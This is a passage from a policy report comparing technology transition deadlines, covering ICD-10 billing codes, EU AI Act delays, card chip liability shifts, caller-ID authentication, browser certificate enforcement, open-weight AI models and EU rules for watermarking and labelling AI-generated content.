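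Medicare used part of the extra year for *end-to-end testing*, in which a provider sends a test bill, Medicare processes it, and the provider gets back a statement showing what Medicare would have paid. Its three testing weeks in 2015 had the following results:

| Testing week | Test claims | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| January | About 15,000 | 81% |
| April | About 23,000 | 88% |
| July | About 29,000 | 87% |

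An acceptance rate of 87% would have been alarming in real use, but most rejections had nothing to do with diagnosis codes. Some came from mistakes in setting up the tests, such as an invalid provider number. In July, only about 2% of test claims were rejected because of errors in the new codes. However, the participants were volunteers and probably better prepared than most providers.

Doctors also worried that Medicare would refuse to pay if they chose the wrong code from a much longer list. In July 2015, Medicare and the American Medical Association announced that, for one year, Medicare would not deny a doctor's claim just because the code was not specific enough, as long as it was a valid code from the right family. Doctors still had to use the new system from 1 October.

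Medicare's switch to ICD-10 went smoothly. From 1 to 27 October, Medicare received 4.6 million claims a day and rejected 2% for incomplete or invalid information, the same as before the change. It rejected only 0.09% of claims for invalid ICD-10 codes. It denied 10.1% of the claims it processed, compared with the usual 10%. These averages could mask problems at small practices, and they don't cover private insurers. Still, a widespread failure would have been hard to miss, because doctors would have stopped getting paid.

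### The EU's rules for high-risk AI

The EU AI Act requires measures such as risk management, data governance and human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some of these systems are used in areas listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, education and credit. Others are safety components of products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
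|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the listed areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

A law called the Digital Omnibus on AI made the change. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, identifies it as Regulation 2026/1744 and notes that the high-risk duties themselves remain. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that the Act will take full effect in 2028. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the Omnibus also simplified some duties for smaller organisations and expanded restrictions on harmful uses, including intimate deepfakes made without consent.

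Unfinished technical standards were the main practical reason for the delay. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but relies on standards to turn such phrases into tests. A firm that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the law. The European Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they had not finished when the Commission proposed the delay that November. The Commission then missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

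The Commission first proposed that the rules for the listed areas start six months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than December 2027. The final law drops that condition and makes the latest dates the fixed start dates. Fixed dates let firms plan, and they remove the incentive for companies that help write the standards to gain time by working slowly. But the rules could now start before the standards are ready.

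Supporters of the delay argued that firms would otherwise spend money complying with their own interpretations of the law and might have to redo the work once the standards appeared. Smaller firms would find this hardest because they have fewer lawyers and engineers. Opponents, including digital-rights groups, objected that people affected by AI decisions on jobs or credit would wait longer for protection. Firms that had prepared for August 2026 would also have spent money earlier than their competitors and gained little from it.

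Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" by delaying it without fixing this. Firms will also still have to pay to comply. 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, cites an estimate of €29,300 a year for each system. More time may solve the problem if unfinished standards are the main obstacle, but firms will have the same complaint in 2027 if the duties themselves are too heavy.

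### Testing four conditions

A deadline seems more likely to hold if the specifications are final well beforehand, somebody measures readiness, a named body decides whether to go ahead, and delay has a stated price. The following table compares the dates that slipped with those that held:

| Deadline | Final specification | Measured readiness | Who could move the date | Stated price for delay | Result |
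|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root key, 2017 | 3 months before | Yes, but hard to interpret | ICANN | None | Postponed |
| Root key, 2018 | 15 months before | Yes, and better understood | ICANN | None | Held |
| Root key, 2026 | 21 months before | Yes | ICANN | None | Held |
| Television, February 2009 | Years before | Yes | Congress | Partial | Postponed |
| Television, June 2009 | Years before | Yes | Congress | Partial | Held |
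| ICD-10, 2014 | Years before | Little | Health department or Congress | Yes | Postponed |
| ICD-10, 2015 | Years before | Yes | Health department or Congress | Yes | Held |
| AI Act, 2026 | No | No common measure | EU legislators | None | Postponed |

The lack of final specifications largely explains the AI Act's delay. However, the first television deadline and the 2014 deadline for medical codes both slipped even though their specifications were final.

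Measurement helped when people knew what the numbers meant. ICANN's decision to go ahead with the root-key change in 2018 made sense because Müller and colleagues had explained many of the warnings, and because the limit for reversing the change was based on how many people were harmed rather than how many addresses were unready. Measures of AI readiness could mislead in the same way as the early root-key figures. If nine small platforms preserve content provenance records and one very large platform removes them, 90% of platforms are ready, but most viewers may still see no record.

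A named decision-maker is useful only if nobody else can overrule it. Tavenner could promise that Medicare would not ask for another delay, but she could not promise that Congress would keep the date. ICANN controlled both the date and the key, so it did not have this problem.

The cost of a delay does little to hold a deadline if it doesn't fall on the people who need more time. The Medicare agency had estimated that another year's delay to ICD-10 could cost the health industry between $1 billion and $6.6 billion. Much of that would fall on hospitals that had already trained staff, while the doctors' practices that wanted more time would save money in the short run. In the switch to digital television, a delay meant that telephone companies would wait longer for airwaves they had bought from the government for about $19 billion, and public stations expected to pay about $22 million to keep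 analogue transmitters running. Households without a converter bore none of these costs.

In all three changes that eventually happened, somebody dealt with the problem that had caused the previous delay before the date that held. ICANN learned where the warnings came from, Congress paid for more coupons, and Medicare offered tests and leniency to doctors who feared losing income. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest asking whether anyone has dealt with the cause of the last delay before a new date arrives. For the AI Act, that depends on whether the standards bodies finish their standards early enough for firms to apply them.

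### How one extension leads to another

A firm's decision to prepare depends partly on whether it believes the deadline will hold. Suppose a firm that gets ready on time loses 4 if the deadline slips, because it has to run two systems for longer, and a firm that waits loses 16 if the deadline holds. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of a postponement is above 80%. If the authority promises to treat late firms leniently, so that they lose only 1, waiting becomes worthwhile once that chance exceeds 20%.

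Each extension makes firms think another is more likely, which can itself make another more likely. The Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange, a health-industry body that surveyed preparations for ICD-10, found that many organisations did not make full use of the extra time from the 2014 extension. In early 2015, respondents named uncertainty about further delays as one of their main obstacles. But an extension doesn't always slow firms down. Swift found that the use of structured addresses rose faster after its 2026 postponement.

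Leniency also need not weaken a deadline if it excuses mistakes in using the new system but not failure to adopt it. Medicare excused doctors who chose an imprecise new code, but not those who kept using old codes. This made switching less risky without rewarding delay. An agent-identity scheme could similarly forgive errors in newly issued credentials for a few months while still refusing agents without credentials.

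### When postponing is right

ICANN had good reasons to postpone in 2017, even though later evidence suggests that most of the unready systems served few people. The old key was still secure, so waiting carried little risk. Going ahead might have cut off an unknown number of users, and ICANN could not have reversed the change instantly because resolvers can keep old key data for up to 48 hours. ICANN could also use the extra time to find out why so many systems lacked the new key.

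The case for the television delay is weaker. A household without a converter would lose news and emergency warnings, but could usually get them back within days by buying one. The strongest argument for the delay was that the government had promised to help pay for converters and then run out of coupons. A few weeks of extra funding before the original date might have achieved much of what the four-month delay did, but Congress acted too late to try this.

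Keeping the AI Act's original deadlines would mostly have caused expense and legal uncertainty, whereas delay harms the people the rules are meant to protect. That makes a short delay easier to defend than a long one, and it is a reason to delay only the duties that depend on missing standards. The EU kept some other duties on their original schedule, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. But it postponed the high-risk duties as a group, including some that a firm could begin without a detailed standard, such as assigning trained staff to oversee a system.

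## What works on firms that are late or refuse?

Some firms miss a deadline even when it isn't postponed. Swift converted late banks' messages and charged for the service. American card networks made late shops pay for fraud, the telephone regulator gave small carriers more time, and browser makers and email providers rejected whatever broke their rules. All of them had some power over the late firms. A developer, perhaps in another country, that has published its AI model for anyone to download is much harder to pressure.

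### Making late shops pay for fraud

A *liability shift* is a rule that makes whoever has not adopted a measure pay for the resulting losses. Card networks used one in the United States to replace magnetic stripes with chips. A stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate card. A chip generates a new code for each payment, which makes counterfeiting almost impossible in shops, according to Visa's *EMV Liability Shift*. But the chip helps only if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that reads it, so each had a reason to wait for the other.

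Until October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when somebody used a counterfeit copy in a shop. From 1 October, the loss fell on the bank or the shop, whichever had not adopted chips. If a criminal copied the stripe of a chip card and used the copy at an old terminal, the shop paid. EMV Connection's industry guide *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?* notes that this was not a mandate, so a shop could keep its old terminal and accept the risk.

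That made the date easy to keep. In May 2015, Visa was holding to the schedule it had published in 2011, although merchant groups had reportedly asked for more time (interview in FinTech Futures, *Visa Sticking to October EMV Liability Shift*, 2015). Fewer than one storefront in ten was ready that October, but customers could still pay everywhere. When Swift faced a similar lack of readiness in 2026, keeping its date would have meant rejecting payments.

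Visa's counts show how adoption grew. The first comes from PYMNTS, and the later ones from Visa (2016), Visa's *One Year Anniversary of U.S. Chip Card Launch Marks Significant Progress* (2016) and further reports by PYMNTS:

| Date | Merchants accepting chip cards | Share of US storefronts |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the liability shift, 2015 | 392,000 | Under 10% |
| September 2016 | 1.46 million | 36% |
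| September 2017 | 2.5 million | 55% |
| March 2019 | No figure | About 75% |

A new terminal cost roughly $1,000. A shop that lost $5,000 a year to counterfeit cards would recover that in about ten weeks, while a café that lost $50 a year would need 20 years. The rule therefore put the most pressure on shops where criminals were most active and gave many others little reason to hurry.

Some shops were late through no fault of their own. They had bought chip terminals but had to wait for payment companies to certify them, and they paid for the fraud while they waited. In 2016, the networks eased the rule, and Visa stopped banks from passing on counterfeit losses below $25. Shops sued over the delays, and Visa and Mastercard eventually agreed to settle for nearly $200 million.

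Counterfeit fraud at merchants with chip terminals was 66% lower in June 2017 than two years earlier, according to Visa figures in PYMNTS's *Visa Says Chip Cards Reduced Counterfeit Fraud By 66 Percent*. Brake Guia (2018), in *Visa*, reported a fall of 70% a few months later. Both figures exclude merchants without chip terminals. In the first year, counterfeit fraud fell by 52% at chip merchants but by 14% across all merchants. If chip merchants had suffered half of the original losses, fraud at the other merchants would have risen by 24%. Criminals had probably moved to the terminals that still relied on the magnetic stripe.

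Card thieves also moved online, where they need only the card's details. The Federal Reserve's payments study found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Total card fraud went up in the year after the liability shift, though chips did not cause all of the rise in remote fraud, because online shopping was growing anyway.

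Fuel pumps had a later date from the start, October 2017. The networks moved it to October 2020 and then, during the pandemic, to April 2021. Adding a chip reader to an old pump could mean replacing the whole pump and breaking up the concrete around it, so the extra time was reasonable. But it also gave criminals a well-known place to use counterfeit cards for five and a half years after shops became liable.

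A liability shift needs a loss that somebody can measure and trace. A card network can identify which terminal accepted a counterfeit card and how much was lost, and it can recover that amount from the shop's bank. When a platform strips the provenance record from a fake video, usually nobody can calculate the resulting harm or show that the record would have prevented it.

### Extra time for small telephone companies

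Callers who want to deceive people often *spoof* their number, displaying a false one, such as that of the victim's bank. STIR/SHAKEN, the American system for authenticating caller ID, requires the carrier that puts a call on the network to sign it cryptographically. The carrier that delivers the call then checks the signature. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, describes three levels of *attestation*, the signing carrier's statement of what it knows about the caller. The robocall figures below come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026); TransNexus sells software for signing calls and blocking robocalls.

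| Attestation level | What the carrier asserts | Robocalls among calls signed at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 1.6% |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer but has not verified the link to the number | 3.8% |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B | 7.8% |

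Large carriers had to start signing calls by 30 June 2021. Carriers with 100,000 lines or fewer had a *grace period*, which is extra time for some participants to comply after a legal deadline, until June 2023. The FCC reasoned that signing would cost small carriers a lot relative to their revenue, and that a delay would do little harm because they had few subscribers.

But a carrier with few subscribers can still place millions of calls. FCC (2021) cited new evidence that some small carriers appeared to be originating "a large and increasing quantity" of illegal robocalls. That December, the FCC moved the deadline up by a year for small carriers without their own network facilities, which it considered the most likely source (FCC, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, 2022). Fierce Network reports that this affected about 330 of the 1,768 companies in the FCC's data. Any small carrier that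 the FCC caught originating illegal robocalls had only 90 days to comply.

The FCC had judged the risk by how many customers each carrier had, but robocallers can choose their carrier. An exemption for small AI developers could fail the same way, because anyone who wants unmarked images can choose an exempt generator.

Older equipment left a wider gap, because the signature travels with the call as internet data, which older telephone networks cannot carry. Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* explains that a call loses its signature if it passes through even one of these networks. VON (2025), a trade group for internet calling, cites an industry estimate that over 60% of signed calls arrive without their attestation. The largest carriers do much better among themselves, and TNS (2025), a company that analyses calls, found that 84% of the traffic between them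 was signed and verified.

TransNexus found that the share of calls arriving signed fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. In its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, the company said it suspected that some carriers were deliberately sending calls over older networks to hide that they had signed them. The share was 42.3% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* and rose to 54.8% in August, the highest the company has recorded, but that was more than five years after the first deadline. The data come from hundreds of carriers that use TransNexus' products, so the national figure may differ.

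A signature is also less reliable than it seems, because the signing carrier chooses the attestation level. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given the top level, A, to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that played an AI-generated imitation of then-President Joe Biden's voice. The American Bankers Association looked at 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or B attestation. Carriers earn money from the calls they carry, so they have a reason not to question customers closely. The levels are still somewhat informative, since calls signed at level C were about five times as likely to be robocalls as those signed at level A.

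The FCC can also cut a carrier off by removing it from a public database in which every carrier must describe how it prevents illegal calls. Other carriers may accept calls only from companies listed there. In December 2024, the FCC told 2,411 carriers to correct their entries or explain why they should stay listed. It removed 185 carriers on 6 August 2025 and more than 1,200 on 25 August (FCC, 2025). Together, these made up about 13.7% of all entries, and other carriers had two business days to stop taking their calls, according to TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025). On 13 November 2026, the FCC removed eight more for ignoring requests to help trace suspicious calls, bringing the total since January 2025 to over 1,400, according to Keith's *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (2026).

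The database soon grew back after the removals. TransNexus's percentage implies that the database held between 10,000 and 10,900 entries before August 2025, and by April 2026 it held 10,872. Many of the new entrants are no doubt legitimate, but the FCC worries that expelled operators set up new companies to get back in. In May 2026, it proposed requiring carriers to investigate the companies they take calls from and to block most unsigned calls that arrive as internet data. It also proposed banning the deliberate routing of calls over older networks when a modern route is available.

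### Refusal by browsers and email providers

A *gatekeeper* is a firm or body, such as a browser maker, network operator or app store, that others must go through and that can refuse non-adopters. The FCC's database makes every carrier a gatekeeper by law. Browser makers and email providers have the same power without a regulator's backing.

A website proves its identity with a certificate from a company called a *certificate authority*. Browsers accept certificates from any authority on their lists, so one careless authority can put every website at risk. In 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to create false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

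Google responded with *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs that anyone can search for certificates an authority should not have issued. Google's Chrome browser began requiring authorities to log one class of certificates in 2015, and all new certificates from the end of April 2018. If a site's certificate falls under the rule but is missing from the logs, Chrome shows visitors a warning instead of the page. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues (2019), many of them at Google, measured the errors that Chrome users saw and found wide adoption with very little disruption. Most website owners had to do nothing, because the authorities could log certificates for them.

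In 2015, Google used the logs to discover that Symantec, a large certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Two years later, Google accused Symantec of failing to supervise the issuing of at least 30,000 certificates, a number that Symantec called exaggerated. Symantec had issued about 30% of all valid certificates in 2015, so rejecting them overnight would have blocked much of the web. Chrome instead stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in two steps, in April and October 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor.

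Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, postponed its own final step because more than 1% of the million most popular sites still used Symantec certificates. A gatekeeper that blocks too much drives its users to a rival. In 2024, Google used a gentler method on another certificate authority, Entrust. Chrome rejected Entrust's new certificates but accepted existing ones until they expired.

Email providers took a similar approach to bulk senders. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced rules that would take effect from February 2024. Anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses has to prove that the messages come from the domain they name, let recipients unsubscribe with one click, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Google began by returning temporary errors for a small share of the messages that broke the rules, so senders would notice the problem before they lost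 much mail. In April 2024, it started rejecting a gradually increasing share of them.

Google later reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. This self-reported figure measures adoption rather than safety, since a spammer can register a domain and authenticate messages from it, much as a dishonest carrier can sign its own robocalls. But authentication makes it harder to impersonate somebody else's domain, and it lets providers track how each domain behaves over time.

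The main objection is that the browser makers are unelected and their decisions can't be appealed to anyone independent. Chrome has roughly two-thirds of the world's browser users, so a certificate authority that Google rejects can hardly stay in business. Google also runs its own certificate authority. It publishes its rules, and the browser makers discuss many cases in public, but the company that makes the accusation also decides the outcome. In the American telephone system, an industry body can revoke a carrier's right to sign calls, but the carrier can appeal to the FCC. No carrier had appealed by May 2026.

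Allowing appeals can also be risky, because an unsafe certificate authority can do a lot of damage while it waits for a hearing. Governments may also overrule a gatekeeper that is right. A 2024 EU law requires browsers to recognise website certificates from authorities that EU governments have approved, and hundreds of security researchers warned beforehand that this could force browsers to trust an authority they considered unsafe. One compromise is to let the gatekeeper refuse a firm immediately and give that firm a quick independent review afterward.

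### Models that anyone can download

An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run and change the model without the developer's help. Before release, a government can regulate a developer within its borders, but no network can disconnect a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published an investigation of open-weight models from China. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The chairs argue that models are a harder problem because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. They also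 note that a user can strip the safeguards from the recent Chinese model most capable of cyberattacks with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

The comparison with Huawei is convincing about how hard the models are to find, but less so about how hard they are to replace. An engineer can see an antenna on a mast, whereas a renamed model inside a supplier's software may leave no visible trace. But the chairs themselves say that replacing a model can take months, and the work doesn't involve removing physical equipment. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes their warning that removal across the country would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. It would take that long and cost that much only if the models had spread widely before anyone kept track of them.

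The investigation focused on Airbnb, the delivery firm DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. None of them immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. So there was no payment to block, and probably no customer data going to China. The chairs worry that the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that companies will come to depend on them.

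The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) finds that Chinese models are popular because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, although its press release accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted". The report also finds that no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. Much of the political response has therefore concentrated on offering a substitute. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans asked the president to back low-cost American models. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A good substitute would attract companies that chose a Chinese model for its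 price, but not users who want a model without safeguards.

Governments and companies still control some of the places where people obtain or use models. Hosting sites can delete a model, which stops new downloads from that site. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the hosting site Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. The news site 404 Media soon found more than 5,000 of them on another host, Hugging Face. Deletion works better if the main hosts act together and early, before many people have made copies.

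Cloud providers have more influence over large models, because few firms own enough computers to run them. A provider can easily drop a model from the menu it offers customers, but a customer can still rent a machine and load a renamed copy. That is hard to stop without inspecting what customers run, and many businesses would object to inspection. Providers have no such control over small models, which run on an ordinary laptop.

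App store suspensions can put pressure on foreign developers that offer their models through an app. In February 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot disappeared from South Korea's app stores after the country's privacy regulator objected to how the company handled personal data. It returned about two months later, after DeepSeek made changes. The suspension gave DeepSeek a reason to cooperate, but people who had already installed the app could keep using it, and anyone could still download DeepSeek's models.

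Public procurement may be the most practical of these controls, since a government can set conditions for its suppliers without imposing a general ban. The House chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A supplier can comply only if it knows which models its products contain, including those inside software it has bought. The government would therefore have to require an inventory first and set a later deadline for removing the models.

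None of these controls would stop a determined criminal. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House chairs, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

Shared safety measures depend less on controlling the model when others can do the checking. A shop can refuse an unidentified AI agent, whatever model the agent runs on. A business that uses a foreign model can report an incident even if the developer won't. Content provenance is harder, because someone who runs an image generator at home can leave out the provenance record and the watermark. A platform can still show which files have a valid record, but it can't assume that a file without one is AI-generated.

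| Instrument | Precondition | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Liability shift | Somebody can measure the loss and trace it to the firm that didn't adopt | Fraud moves to places the rule doesn't cover |
| Grace period for small firms | Small firms cause little of the harm | Wrongdoers move to the exempt firms |
| Conversion for a fee | The old format contains the information the new one needs | Firms put off changing |
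| Removal from an official register | Every other firm has to refuse those not listed | Honest customers lose service, and expelled operators may return under new names |
| Refusal by a private gatekeeper | Most users depend on a few gatekeepers | Private firms hold power without independent appeal |
| Removal by hosting sites | The main hosts act together before copies spread | Users move to other hosts |
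| Removal by app stores | The developer wants to reach users through an app | Ordinary users lose access, while existing copies keep working |
| Refusal by cloud providers | The model needs rented computers, and the provider can recognise it | Providers have to inspect customers' work |
| Procurement rules | Suppliers know which models their products contain | Suppliers pay for inventories and replacements |

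## What does the labelling of AI-generated content show about a staged legal rollout?

Several governments now require companies to mark AI-generated content, but they differ on who must comply first. The EU began in August 2026 with the companies that offer AI generators. It has set no date for social platforms to keep or display the marks, although all eight platforms in The Washington Post's trial removed the record that marked a video as AI-generated. California gave platforms a later start date than generator companies, while China and India each set a single date for both.

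### Signed records, watermarks and visible labels

The signed statements in a C2PA record sit in a block of data in the file, called a *manifest*. The manifest ties them to a picture with a *hash*, a short string of characters that changes if the picture changes. Anyone can use software to recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the manifest. A certificate names the company that holds the signing key. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own manifest and keeps the earlier one.

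The manifest is easy to lose because it is stored beside the picture's data. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, and a program that saves the picture in another format may not copy the manifest. The new file then looks like one that never had a manifest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore describes a C2PA manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent".

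An invisible watermark is part of the content. In an image, it consists of small changes to the pixels that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) compares published methods and lists a detection rate above 99% for SynthID, Google's image watermark, after common edits. But no watermark is secure against a determined attacker who has full access to the model.

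A text watermark works through the choice of words. In one well-known method, the model uses a secret key at each step to divide its vocabulary of tokens (words or parts of words) into "green" and "red" ones, and slightly favours the green. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the watermark raises the share of green tokens in the text to 65%. A text of 200 tokens would then contain about 130 green ones, and only about one in 75,000 unmarked texts of that length would contain at least that many by chance. A text of 40 tokens would contain about 26, and one in 25 unmarked texts would match that by chance, so short texts produce too many false alarms. Paraphrasing also weakens the watermark, because whoever rewrites the text chooses words without the key.

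People can read a visible label without special software. If the label is part of the picture, it survives a screenshot, though somebody can still crop it out. A label that a platform displays next to a post is easier to lose, because it stays behind when a user downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere.

### What each EU date covers

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets different duties for *providers*, which offer AI systems, and *deployers*, the organisations that use them. Providers of generative systems must mark the output so that software can detect it. Deployers must tell people when content is a deepfake, meaning a realistic AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video of existing people, places or events. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

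| Date | What starts | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | Nothing; the final voluntary code comes out | Nobody |
| 2 August 2026 | Marking by machine-readable means | Providers of systems new to the EU market from that date |
| 2 August 2026 | Visible disclosure of deepfakes and some text | All deployers that the rule covers |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by machine-readable means | Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August |
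| 2 February 2027 | A way for different companies' detectors to work together | Providers that signed the code |

The grace period applies only to marking. Article 111(4), which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces from the official text, gives older systems until 2 December to comply with Article 50(2) and mentions no other duty. An advertiser that published a deepfake in September had to disclose it, even if the system that generated it did not yet have to mark it. Most of the chatbots and image generators that people used that summer were older systems, as Ball (2026) points out in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, so most AI-generated content did not have to be marked until December.

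Firms learned late that they would have a grace period. In June, the law firm Slaughter and May described it on the assumption that legislators would adopt the amending law in time. That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the official journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the duty began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A careful firm could not have counted on the extra time in its plans. The maximum fine for failing to mark content is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

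### What firms could build in seven weeks

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) puts the general duty into technical terms. Providers that sign it agree to mark images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs with both a digitally signed record and an invisible watermark. A chatbot's plain text can't carry a record, so it needs only the watermark, and texts shorter than 200 tokens need neither. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC concludes that no other technology meets the code's criteria for a signed record.

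Signatories also have to offer a free detector, preserve existing records when users feed marked files into their systems, and forbid users from deliberately removing marks. The marks should survive compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible. However, the code sets no minimum test score. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their own marks, and national authorities can review the results.

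The final code came out 53 days before the duty began, whereas American securities firms had 15 months between the final rule and the move to next-day settlement. But AI companies had known about Article 50 for two years. Cooley's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025) reports that the first draft of the code, from December 2025, already took a "multilayered" approach. A company that started work then had seven and a half months before the duty began.

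For images, much of the technology was already available. OpenAI and Google had been attaching C2PA records for some time, and a company could adopt another firm's watermark instead of inventing one. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in using SynthID. Seven weeks was plausibly enough for a firm that already had a signing system to add such a watermark, but probably not for a firm that had to design one and test it against cropping, compression and deliberate attack.

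Text was harder because the requirements changed. An earlier draft that Mondaq summarises would have let providers rely on *logging* or *fingerprinting* for text. Logging keeps a copy of each output, while fingerprinting keeps a short description that software can match later. Under the final code, both are optional and neither is enough by itself. A company that had built a log for its chatbot therefore learned in June that it also needed a watermark.

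According to Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*, Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text. Critics objected that a watermark must make the writing worse because it influences the model's choice of words. Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers. A company would still want to check the effect on quality for itself in every language its model supports, which is hard to do in seven weeks.

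The drafters gave firms longer where no standard existed. Each watermark usually needs its own detector, so someone checking a picture might have to try every company's detector. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this. They can use a common method for sending queries to one another's detectors, include in the content a public signpost to the right detector, or build a shared detector.

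Seven weeks was therefore enough time to finish a project that had started from the draft, but too short to complete one from scratch. The drafters could have helped by publishing the requirements for signed records early, since these were the most settled, and those for text watermarks later.

### Who signed, and what they have marked

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). The section for providers had 103 signatories and the section for deployers had 219, so 56 organisations signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. But the total is a poor measure of coverage because it counts a small consultancy the same as Google.

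xAI, Amazon, Apple, Adobe, TikTok and Midjourney are not on the list. That does not amount to a refusal, and the law applies to them anyway. A company that doesn't sign has to show national authorities that its own methods are adequate, and each authority assesses them separately. Adobe's absence is especially weak evidence of resistance to marking, since Adobe helped found C2PA and builds its records into its own software.

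Companies have more openly opposed another EU code, the one for general-purpose AI models. In 2025, Meta refused to sign it, arguing that it restricted innovation, and xAI signed only one chapter (Euronews, 2025). Meta did sign the marking code. Google also signed the marking code, although Massin warned that too many overlapping labels could confuse people.

Signing the code is separate from marking content. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) checked files from several generators before they were posted to social platforms. An image and a video from xAI's Grok both had C2PA records, though xAI hadn't signed the code. In an image from Meta, which had signed, the study found the simpler IPTC tag but no C2PA record or watermark. Its watermark checks covered only Google's and OpenAI's systems, so it could have missed one of Meta's own. Meta's existing generator also had until December to comply.

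Indicator looked for the detectors in August, found them for six of thirteen companies, and fooled all but one. This is bad for users, but it doesn't necessarily show that companies broke the law, because the grace period still covered older systems. Both tests took place before the 2 December deadline, so they can serve as a baseline for judging whether it made a difference.

### How many marks reach the viewer

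Audits of platforms have measured the later stages of a file's journey:

| Audit | Sample | Platforms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, 2025 | 1 video | 8 | None kept the record; one gave a notice |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | 5 | 169 posts labelled, or 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | 5 | The best platforms labelled 67% |

The two Indicator figures aren't comparable, because the first is an average for all five platforms and the second is for the best ones, so they don't show that labelling doubled. The second audit does show that a platform can label every file from one generator and miss some from another. IPTC reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every file from OpenAI. But some images from Meta's generator got a label on Meta's own Instagram and not on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube.

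These audits also did not measure whether platforms kept the record in each file. Indicator counted labels, but a platform can read a record, display a label and then delete the record. Someone who downloaded the picture and sent it to a friend would then pass on an unmarked file.

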